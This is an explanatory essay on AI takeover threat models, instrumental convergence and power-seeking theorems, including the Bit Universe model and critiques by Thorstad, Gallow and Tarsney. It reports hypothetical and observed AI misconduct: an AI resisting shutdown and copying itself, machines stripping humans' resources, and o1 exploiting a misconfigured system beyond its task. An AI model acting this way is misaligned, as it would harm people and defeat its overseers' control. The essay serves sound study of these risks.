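The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have argued that an AI able to take control would not necessarily want to. People and other animals inherited competitive urges from ancestors who fought over food, mates and rank, but an engineered machine has no such ancestry. It could be good at solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

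Critics who raise this objection reject the fourth premise. They deny that an AI able to put people in the gorillas' position would want to do so, but they do not dispute that intelligence helped humans dominate gorillas. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She writes that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no desires of its own. She also describes a view on which such models are less like individual minds than like libraries, markets or the printing press, which help people use what others know.

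Pinker and LeCun are right that high intelligence alone would not make a machine want to be in charge, and their objection rules out the cruder argument based on the assumption that it would. But people did not come to dominate gorillas because they wished to. The miners who ate gorillas in Kahuzi-Biega wanted food and minerals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with no urge to rule might still seek power. The AI's goal could also come from a person.

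Even an agent that wants what others have may do better by avoiding a fight. A reader of the LessWrong post brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious violence. Two animals meet over something worth *V*. Hawks fight for it, while Doves back down from Hawks and share with other Doves. When two Hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury that does harm *C*. If *C* is larger than *V*, the proportion of Hawks in the population settles at *V*/*C*, so Hawks are rarer when injuries are worse. In a version of this game called Chicken, a player who visibly cannot back down can beat a more intelligent opponent.

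These games give some reason for hope, because they show that greater intelligence doesn't always win and that conflict isn't always worth it. But both sides in these games can hurt each other, while gorillas can do almost nothing to deter people from hunting or mining. Whether people could deter an AI depends on how much they could still harm it.

### One dominant AI or many rivals

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. An AI with such a lead would no longer have to bargain with anyone. In his account, whether one AI could get so far ahead depends largely on how fast it improves. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a rival project a few months behind would have no time to catch up. If that improvement took decades, several projects would probably reach the same level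 at about the same time.

Vinding doubts that any single system could race ahead like this. Machines have long helped people design better machines. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of the chip maker Intel. Its engineers design faster chips using software that runs on Intel's own chips, yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. Most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than once or twice. People or machines could build more of them, but that takes materials and time.

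In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky answers Chollet's version of this point by arguing that a clever enough AI might not need the rest of the economy. If it could work out which proteins would fold into any shape it wanted, it could design its own biology and then build molecular machinery that made more of itself. This is one of the main disagreements between the two sides. If thought can replace factories, one AI could get far ahead of everyone else; otherwise, it would have to rely for a long time on mines, power stations and people. Nobody has built the kind of industry Yudkowsky describes or knows how many slow experiments it would take.

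If there were many rival AIs, none would have a decisive strategic advantage. That could help people, since one AI might find them useful as allies against another, or they might set AIs to watch each other. Yudkowsky thinks the number of AIs matters little if, seen from outside, they pursue goals coherently, since a hundred agents that act as one have the same effect as one. Real rivals would not act as one, but gorillas have gained little from divisions among humans. Grauer's gorillas died in large numbers during a war between people. Competing AIs could harm people in the same way even if none were dominant. People might also gradually lose economic influence to them.

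### Russell's slow and fast routes

Russell told NDTV that loss of control could happen slowly or quickly. He thinks the slow route has already begun. An office worker teaches an AI to do part of the job, then more of it, until the employer no longer needs the worker. The same thing happens in companies, universities and governments. As people do less thinking, they get worse at it, which makes them more dependent on the machines and more willing to hand over further work.

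On the fast route, powerful machines decide that people are a threat and get rid of them. Russell says that AI systems already show a strong instinct for self-preservation, and that they could act on the physical world in ways people might not understand. He suggests that machines might block sunlight from the Earth for a few days or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

The fast route requires much more, because an AI would have to see people as a threat, have the means to destroy them and expect to survive the attempt. There is no practical way under known physics to stop sunlight from reaching the Earth, and Vinding's point has some force here because people know enough about the Sun to see how hard that would be. Russell's case for the fast route depends less on these examples than on the possibility of methods nobody has thought of.

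The slow route requires only that handing over the next task looks worthwhile each time. It could happen without a decisive strategic advantage, hostility or superintelligence. It also fits what Herrmann and colleagues found, because if human power comes largely from what people learn from each other, people could lose much of it within a few generations by ceasing to learn. Dependence on tools is not always harmful, though. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food, yet they eat well. The risk is greater when nobody can do the work any more or take it back from the machines.

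On the fast route, the AI removes people because they might interfere with it, and on the slow route, people give up control themselves. Neither is a contest over resources, but either could leave an AI free to take what people need if it had a reason to.

Russell asks how people could retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. They probably couldn't, but the question assumes that the more intelligent machines developers are trying to build will also be more powerful.

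### How far present systems are from control

Some AI systems are already far better than most people at hard intellectual work. Russell told NDTV that they are better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors, and NDTV reports that a researcher at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because it needs no laboratory and others can check the result, but being good at it gives people very little power over anyone.

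In The Yale Review, Mitchell stresses that these systems' abilities are uneven. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those tests used models from 2025 or before, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. Her more lasting point is that an AI's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another, whereas a person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do simple sums.

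A system with uneven abilities can still be dangerous. It could be very bad at counting kiwis but very good at breaking into computers or persuading people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even very capable systems to fail at some tasks that look easy, so such failures alone don't disprove high general intelligence. It also warns against inferring broad ability from excellent results on one kind of test.

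No present system has a decisive strategic advantage. AI models run on hardware that companies own and power, and people still decide what most of them may do. It is harder to say how far people have gone along the slow route, which depends on what they hand over as well as what the machines can do. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell says that ten years later AI has replaced no radiologists, and there is a shortage of them. She attributes such failed forecasts partly to the fact that a job is more than a list of tasks. But employers can also hand over work too early, and they may put a system that makes strange mistakes in charge of something important because it is cheap and usually right.

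## Why would an AI without malice take what people need?

An AI could harm people because it had a use for something they need, as miners harmed gorillas. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any machine with a goal would have a use for such things. He thinks that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers are very careful, will resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the danger to others. Its only goal is to win at chess, but it can't win while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more often.

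Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but they come from reasoning rather than from the inherited urges that Pinker and LeCun had in mind. The robot only has to work out that more resources would mean more wins. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions a more extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, consumes the Earth to build computers that can search for a proof faster.

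In 2012 Bostrom generalised the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He wrote that some means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to that last step. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. People who pursue money also seldom pursue it without limit. To support fears of catastrophe, the thesis would have to be that many agents are likely to seek so many resources or so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. This is a much stronger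 claim than that resources are useful, and it needs a stronger argument.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro and Bostrom's argument into a mathematical model, partly to answer people who thought a powerful AI would leave humanity alone.

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. The state of region *i*, written *s*ᵢ, describes everything in it at a given moment, including any people. A single agent holds a pool of resources. At each time step, it distributes some of the pool among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up, return them or produce new ones. Anything it doesn't use stays in the pool. A resource can be energy, matter, or a machine or technique that makes new actions possible.

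After a finite number of steps the agent stops. It judges its plan only by the final state of the universe, and its utility function, which is its way of scoring outcomes, adds up a separate score for each region:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in, whether the region holds a city or bare rock. The agent's only reason to act in such a region is to get something it can use elsewhere.

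The theorems rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate at least that much. Strictly, the example fits the definition only if building the panels and waiting for them to generate that energy count as a single action, since the agent has less energy in between. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's main plan if it uses only resources that the main plan doesn't need in other regions.

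### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans. Then at least one of its best plans takes resources from region *i*. If *b* is a best plan that takes nothing from the region, and *c* is the same plan with the cheap lunch added, then U(*c*) = U(*b*), because the cheap lunch doesn't reduce the resources available elsewhere and its effects on region *i* don't change the score. Since the two plans tie, the agent could equally well leave the region alone.

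**Theorem 2.** The tie disappears once the agent has a use for what it could take. Let *u* be the best score it can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan *b* in the other regions, and that U(*b*) > *u*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, all of its best plans take resources from that region.

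Theorem 3 covers the case where the agent cares to some extent about region *i*. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the most that the region's state can matter to the agent, which is the largest value of |Uᵢ(*s*) − Uᵢ(*s*′)| for any two states *s* and *s*′. Every best plan still takes resources from the region if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ*u*ᵢ, that is, if U(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ.

The proof of Theorem 3 compares two kinds of plan. A plan that takes nothing from region *i* scores at most *u* plus the region's highest possible value. A plan that takes the cheap lunch and uses it for *b* scores at least U(*b*) plus the region's lowest possible value. The highest and lowest values differ by Δ*u*ᵢ. So if U(*b*) − *u* is larger than Δ*u*ᵢ, taking the resources is better even if it leaves the region in its worst possible state.

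These results are narrower than they may sound. An agent counts as "taking resources" from a region if it performs even one action there that yields something new. An agent that put up a single solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy all three theorems without hurting anyone. If people could make the agent lose more than it gained, there would be no cheap lunch and the theorems would not apply. They therefore apply to an AI that is already powerful enough to gain more than it loses by taking things, and don't show how it would become that powerful.

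### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then describe a toy world in which the agent does strip a whole region. In their Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. At the end, it counts the 1s in each region, multiplies each count by the region's weight *w*, and adds up the results. A region has a weight of zero if the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

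Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in region *h*, which starts as 1010. Nobody lives in region *f*, which starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent took nothing from *h*, it would have to burn two of the bits in *f* to get the energy to change the other two. Region *f* would end as XX11 and contribute 2 points. With a weight of zero on *h*, the agent does better by burning all four bits there and using the energy to turn every bit in *f* into a 1, which scores 4. It can't reach 4 any other way, because it needs four units of energy and can't burn any of *f* without losing a place for a 1. People's region ends as XXXX, although the agent gains nothing from destroying the pattern 1010 except the energy.

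A positive weight on *h* may not be enough to protect it. The table shows the agent's best plan for several weights, and the score it would get by leaving *h* unchanged.

| Weight on *h* | *h* at the end | *f* at the end | Score | Score if it left *h* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | XXX1 | 9 | 6 |

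With a weight of 0.4, the agent attaches some value to the 1s in *h* but still burns them. If it kept them and burned only the 0s in *h* and one bit of *f*, it would score 3.8, just below 4. With a weight of 0.75, it keeps the 1s but still burns the 0s, which are worth nothing to it as they are. With a weight of 2, a 1 in *h* is worth more than a 1 in *f*, so the agent burns most of *f* and fills *h* with 1s.

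Theorem 3 explains part of this. *u* is 2, U(*b*) is 4, and Δ*u* for region *h* is four times its weight, because *h* can have between zero and four 1s. The theorem therefore applies when the weight is less than a half. Above that, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the agent may still take resources, as it does at a weight of 0.75. At a weight of 2, the agent takes nothing from *h* and brings in energy from outside, but it still rewrites the region. *h* does not have the pattern 1010 in any row of the table, so if the people there needed that pattern, they would not have it.

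Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI like this one would leave people alone only if taking their resources used up more than it gained, even if richer supplies were available elsewhere. It would trade with people only while trade gained it more than force would. They also think the world the AI prefers is unlikely to suit people, because human preferences are complicated and the AI's preferences were not based on them.

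Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real machine could do in a complicated world. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only crudely. Regions affect each other only through the pool of resources, and the model treats any other agents as part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer the worry about perfect planning by arguing that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region, a powerful machine that came close to maximising would very probably do so too, provided it could work out how. This is reasonable for a machine whose goal is to get as much of something as possible, but not all machines have goals like that.

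### Who sets the weight on people?

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs. He raises five objections to using them, and other theorems like them, as evidence that AI will disempower humanity.

The most damaging objection concerns the weight on people's region, which the model takes as given. A low weight leads to disaster in the Bit Universe, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low one. In reality, the AI's designers would presumably set the weight, and Thorstad says they could easily make it large. The agent would then prefer to move resources into people's region, as it does in the last row of the table. He calls this problem designer neutrality, because the model assumes nothing about what designers would do.

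The last row also suggests a reply, because the agent there gives *h* a large weight but values the wrong thing about it, so it fills the region with 1s. Choosing a large weight is easy, but it may be much harder to write a scoring rule that gives its highest score to a world people would want to live in. Thorstad answers, correctly, that the theorems do not show that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to learn. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to give a machine the right goals, which the model can't settle.

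His next objection, premise shifting, is that the theorems don't prove what the argument requires. He finds it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The argument was supposed to apply to a wide variety of agents, including ones that do care about humanity. Applied to those agents, Theorem 3 shows that they will sometimes take from one region because they can do more good in another, as governments do when they tax one city to build a hospital in a different one. This is frightening only if the agent would take so much that people could never recover control, and none of the theorems shows that it would.

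The agent in the Bit Universe does take that much at low weights, because it values a fourth 1 in *f* as much as the first and the only downside to burning a bit is losing a 1. Many human goals are different. Someone who wants a cup of coffee doesn't want a billion cups, and would stop well before taking over the world's farmland.

Two of the other objections concern the agent's mind. The first, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, is that theorists suppose the agent is clever enough to overcome all of humanity, yet give it a goal as crude as counting 1s. The second is that they assume the agent has no moral understanding or motivation, although there is good evidence that even existing systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments.

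In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in Russell's example. It refused on moral grounds. Thorstad takes this to show that an AI need not interpret a badly worded goal in a disastrous way.

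The test is good evidence against the picture of an AI that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had real laboratories and a strong reason to use them, since people who can explain why theft is wrong sometimes steal. Thorstad accepts that moral understanding and moral motivation are different, as Russell replied to Brooks. But he objects that the theorems assume the motivation would be missing, and says someone has to argue for that.

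He also says the argument requires catastrophic underweighting, his term for a machine giving far too little weight to human disempowerment, or some other error just as severe. A machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. In the example above, if a designer meant to give *h* a weight of 0.75, mistakenly giving it 0.7 would have done people no extra harm, but giving it 0.4 would have led the machine to destroy everything in the region.

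### Would simple fixes work?

Thorstad's remaining objection, threat durability, is that designers might be able to remove the danger fairly easily. He suggests capping the agent's utility, making it risk-averse, or giving it moral rules it may not break for any gain.

Bounding the agent's utility or making it risk-averse would not help much in this model. The model is finite, so the agent's utility is already bounded, and the agent in the example still strips *h*. The agent also knows exactly what each action will do, so it has no risk to avoid. Rules against harming people would help if the designers could state them correctly and the agent followed them.

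Another of his suggestions does change the result. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be a catastrophe, and multiply the action's utility by γ. Suppose it estimates a 0.1 chance that people would accept the destruction of *h*, and is certain they would accept being left alone. Even with a weight of zero on *h*, stripping the region would now score 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, against 2 for leaving it alone. This works only if the agent's estimates are good and it cannot make people approve of things they would otherwise reject.

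Benson-Tilsen and Soares also think the danger is avoidable. They recommend either giving the agent a goal that protects what people value or not building powerful maximisers at all. One alternative to a maximiser, proposed by the economist Herbert Simon in 1956, is an agent that accepts any plan that passes a threshold. Such an agent would not have to take people's resources, but nothing would stop it from doing so. In the Bit Universe, an agent with a threshold of 2 could leave *h* alone, but it could also strip *h*, since 4 also passes the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that one easy way to reach a threshold might be to build a second machine that does maximise.

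### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to avoid assuming what an AI wants by asking which actions would serve most possible goals. The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is the main subject of Thorstad's 2026 paper. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places, so there are three possible endings. If we give each ending a different value and shuffle the values in every possible way, switching off is best in only a third of cases. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that the choice that leaves more options open tends to come out best under such shuffles. They conjecture, but do not prove, that capable agents would therefore tend to gather resources at others' expense.

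Thorstad replies with a variation he calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the single off state with many harmless states that the machine can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. With six such states and the same two places in the room, three quarters of the shuffles would favour counting sheep. If counting shuffles is a good guide to what machines will do, designers can make a machine safe by offering it Dreamland. If it is a bad guide, because a sensible agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the original count isn't good evidence that machines will refuse to be switched off.

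He also argues that the shuffles show little about any real agent, because an agent acts on the goals it has. A person who sees an old lady crossing the street could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Under most shuffles of that person's values, a crime would be the best choice, but people don't get their values by shuffling. The comparison is a fair objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training gives machines good values as reliably as upbringing gives them to people, which is what those who fear misalignment mainly doubt.

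In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep the desires it has, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such tendency towards the other means Bostrom considered convergent, which include acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to keep desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

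Even a preference for keeping options open need not be bad for people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow points out that disempowering humanity might leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

This conflicts less with Theorem 2 than it seems to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent has a plan that the extra resources would improve, so it is not surprising that the agent takes them. Gallow asks about an agent whose desires could be anything, and such an agent may have no use for a given resource or may dislike what it would have to do to get it. The theorem's premise is therefore plausible for machines with ambitious goals, but much less plausible for a machine picked at random from all possible ones.

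### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks that Gallow and Thorstad have both found gaps in the case for instrumental convergence, but that the idea contains some truth. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities for those outcomes. Because we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, he treats its utilities as random, with each outcome equally likely to be its favorite. He excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

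Suppose an agent with randomly chosen goals must choose between two positions. If one lets it do everything the other does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. The agent is practically certain to choose a position that would let it do better whatever its goals were, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could work like this, but admits that supposing they help with every possible goal requires a good deal of idealisation.

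Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict what a random agent would do in all of them. His proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. Position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a one-in-three chance each. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a one-in-two chance and gives the other three a one-in-six chance each. An agent that wants only to avoid one terrible outcome prefers A, which lets it rule that outcome out. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the rest prefers B, which gives it a better chance of getting what it wants. We can't tell which position a random agent would be more likely to choose without knowing more about how its goals came about.

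The prediction is much firmer for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility could do no better than to have such power, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. An AI with a chance at a decisive strategic advantage might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks to get one, unless it already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what AIs would do in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous.

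This answers the complaint that earlier theorems depended on special assumptions about regions or rewards, but not Thorstad's question about the weight on people. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AIs would be random or close to it, and designers may prove able to give them goals that make them unwilling to seek power. An AI might also have a dislike of seeking power separate from its other goals. Still, he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

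The formal work explains well what a maximiser would do if it were indifferent to people and strong enough to gain more than it lost by taking what they have. It doesn't show that any AI is likely to be such a maximiser. That depends on how people build and train AIs, and on how much the AIs come to care about people.

One person's power, in Tarsney's sense, also need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has lost anything. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's. Fuel and farmland are more like this case, because two users can't burn the same barrel of oil.

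## How much could an AI take, and would Earth be worth taking?

People need electricity, minerals, land with enough sun and water to grow food, and a surface cool enough to live on. Machines can use the same land for solar panels, the same water for cooling, and the same minerals for chips and cables. The electricity they run on turns into heat, which warms the surface. How soon machines would interfere with these needs depends on how much they use and how fast that use grows.

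### What data centres use now

Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models, along with much of the rest of the internet. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, which was 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their use in 2025 at 485 TWh. This was a rise of 17 per cent, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in all electricity demand at 3 per cent. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025.

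In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the agency's previous report, notes that this is barely higher than the 945 TWh projected a year earlier. By November the projection had risen to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

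More efficient computers have not stopped this growth. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But more people use AI, and they increasingly use it to make videos or carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply. In the UK, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, though developers won't build all of them.

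The effect on electricity prices is less clear. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the agency has found no consistent link between growth in data centres and higher prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. But if a utility has to build new lines and power stations, households may pay for part of them.

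AI firms also need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, a kind of chip that sits beside the processors. The IEA expects a shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Phones and laptops use other memory chips made by some of the same manufacturers, so the shortage could also affect people who never use AI.

Water is more of a local problem than a global one. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so if data centres got rid of all their heat this way, they would need roughly 0.7 cubic kilometres of water a year. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and the ground. A large site could still strain a dry town's supply, and many power stations need cooling water too.

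People make all these choices today. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI, and governments and grid operators decide whether to let them connect. A household with a higher electricity bill is therefore competing with a company and its customers, not yet with an AI. The figures are mainly a starting point for asking how far such growth could go.

### How much heat could Earth take?

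Data centres' use of 485 TWh a year is an average of about 55 GW. TechRadar gives their capacity as about 120 GW, but they don't run at full power all the time. Nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres, so it intercepts

1,361 × π × (6.371 × 10⁶)² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

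Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. One per cent of what it absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 22,000 times the average power of today's data centres. Reaching that level would take a little over 14 doublings, since 2¹⁴ is about 16,000. At 17 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 4.4 years. The table shows how long it would take to reach this level and two higher ones.

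| Heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 2025 | Years at 17% a year | Years at one doubling a year | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.4 | 64 | 14 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 17.7 | 78 | 18 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 21.1 | 93 | 21 | 48 °C |

The last column is based on the rule that a body gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so 1 per cent more heat raises that temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent. The column leaves out feedbacks. For example, a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With feedbacks, the 1 per cent case would probably lead to nearly 2 °C of warming. It adds about 60 per cent as much heat as doubling carbon dioxide would, and the central estimate for a doubling is about 3 °C.

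Two degrees of warming would do a lot of harm but would not kill everyone. But at one doubling a year, going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent would take less than seven more years, and most of the planet would be too hot for people to live on long before then.

These are extrapolations, not forecasts. The IEA's projection to 2030 implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, which would put the 1 per cent level about 74 years away. One doubling a year is much faster than data centres as a whole have grown, but the newest kind has grown faster than that. Asianet Newsable reports that the capacity of 93 purpose-built AI data centres grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW. They started from a low base, though, and it is much easier to go from 2 GW to 17 GW than from 200,000 GW to 1.7 million GW.

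People could not pay for this growth at anything like today's prices. The world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, while their average electricity use rose by about 8 GW. That is about $70 billion per gigawatt, though some of the money went on sites that weren't yet running. At that price, reaching the 1 per cent level would cost several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. Growth on that scale would be possible only if machines could build and maintain other machines with very little human labour.

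The calculation also assumes that the energy doesn't come from sunlight Earth would have absorbed anyway. A solar panel on the ground mostly moves heat from one place to another, although it adds some if it's darker than the ground it covers. If machines ran on solar power, people would lose land well before the heat became a problem. In a sunny place, a panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity averages about 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Today's data centres could run on about 1,400 square kilometres of such panels, slightly less than the area of Greater London. Supplying 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa.

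Proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly 4 × 10²² joules, enough for about a year at the 1 per cent level. Nuclear fusion could provide that much power for hundreds of millions of years using deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from the sea, though nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could kill people without anyone intending it, because waste heat from its power stations and computers could make Earth too hot for them. An AI that had fusion and automated factories could keep building until it had trouble getting rid of the heat. People would reach their limit first, because a healthy person dies after several hours in humid air at 35 °C, while computer chips can run at 80 °C.

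The physics is sound, and the argument holds even if the AI doesn't want anyone's land or body. People would be harmed by accident, like gorillas caught in snares, rather than hunted. But the argument assumes that the AI would keep building on Earth even as the planet heated up. Heat makes computers harder to cool, so the AI would have its own reason to put new machines somewhere else.

### Why not leave Earth alone and use the rest of space?

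Many people who doubt the resource argument say that a superintelligence would not need Earth, because nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system is elsewhere. Machines don't need air or food, so space would suit them much better than it suits people. The physicist Frank Tipler expects AIs, not people, to settle space.

Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines that an AI builds a Dyson shell, a vast set of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to pass through. Earth's disc has an area of π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius, and the sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance *d* has an area of 4π*d*². So Earth's share of the Sun's output is

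*R*²/(4*d*²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)²/(4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. People who raise the objection take the smallness of this number as reassuring. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same share of his fortune, but he won't hand it over just because he is rich. He might if he wanted to, but then his wanting to is what matters, and the size of his fortune explains very little.

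Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with their model. It is a good answer to the claim that the size of space would be enough to protect people, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it shows anything more. He points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 GW would keep everyone's body going, "if Something wanted to do that to us". Feeding people with ordinary crops would take much more sunlight, because crops turn well under 1 per cent of it into food. But even if the AI left Earth all the sunlight that reaches it, the AI would give up only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Whether an AI would care enough to do so is a separate question.

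The reply assumes that at least one AI would want all the energy it could get. An AI with a modest goal might use a few gigawatts and stop. MIRI's essay argues that companies wouldn't be satisfied with such a system. In its example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The essay also describes a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

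Yudkowsky is right that companies want persistent systems, and o1 was certainly persistent. But o1 was looking for one piece of text, and persistence in a limited task is different from seeking ever more energy. A company would also have little reason to sell an AI that used up the sunlight its customers needed. His argument is stronger if there are many AIs, because a single one with an unlimited goal could take everything left by the AIs with limited goals.

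### What would an AI use first?

The asteroid belt is a poor example of the riches of space, though writers often cite it. Its asteroids together have about one 2,500th of Earth's mass. Sunlight there is about a seventh as strong as it is near Earth, so a solar panel in the belt would collect about as much energy as one in a sunny desert, even though it would never have a night. The belt's attractions are that nobody lives there and that lifting material off a small asteroid takes very little energy. The Sun and the giant planets hold far more material than Earth does, but they are much harder to use.

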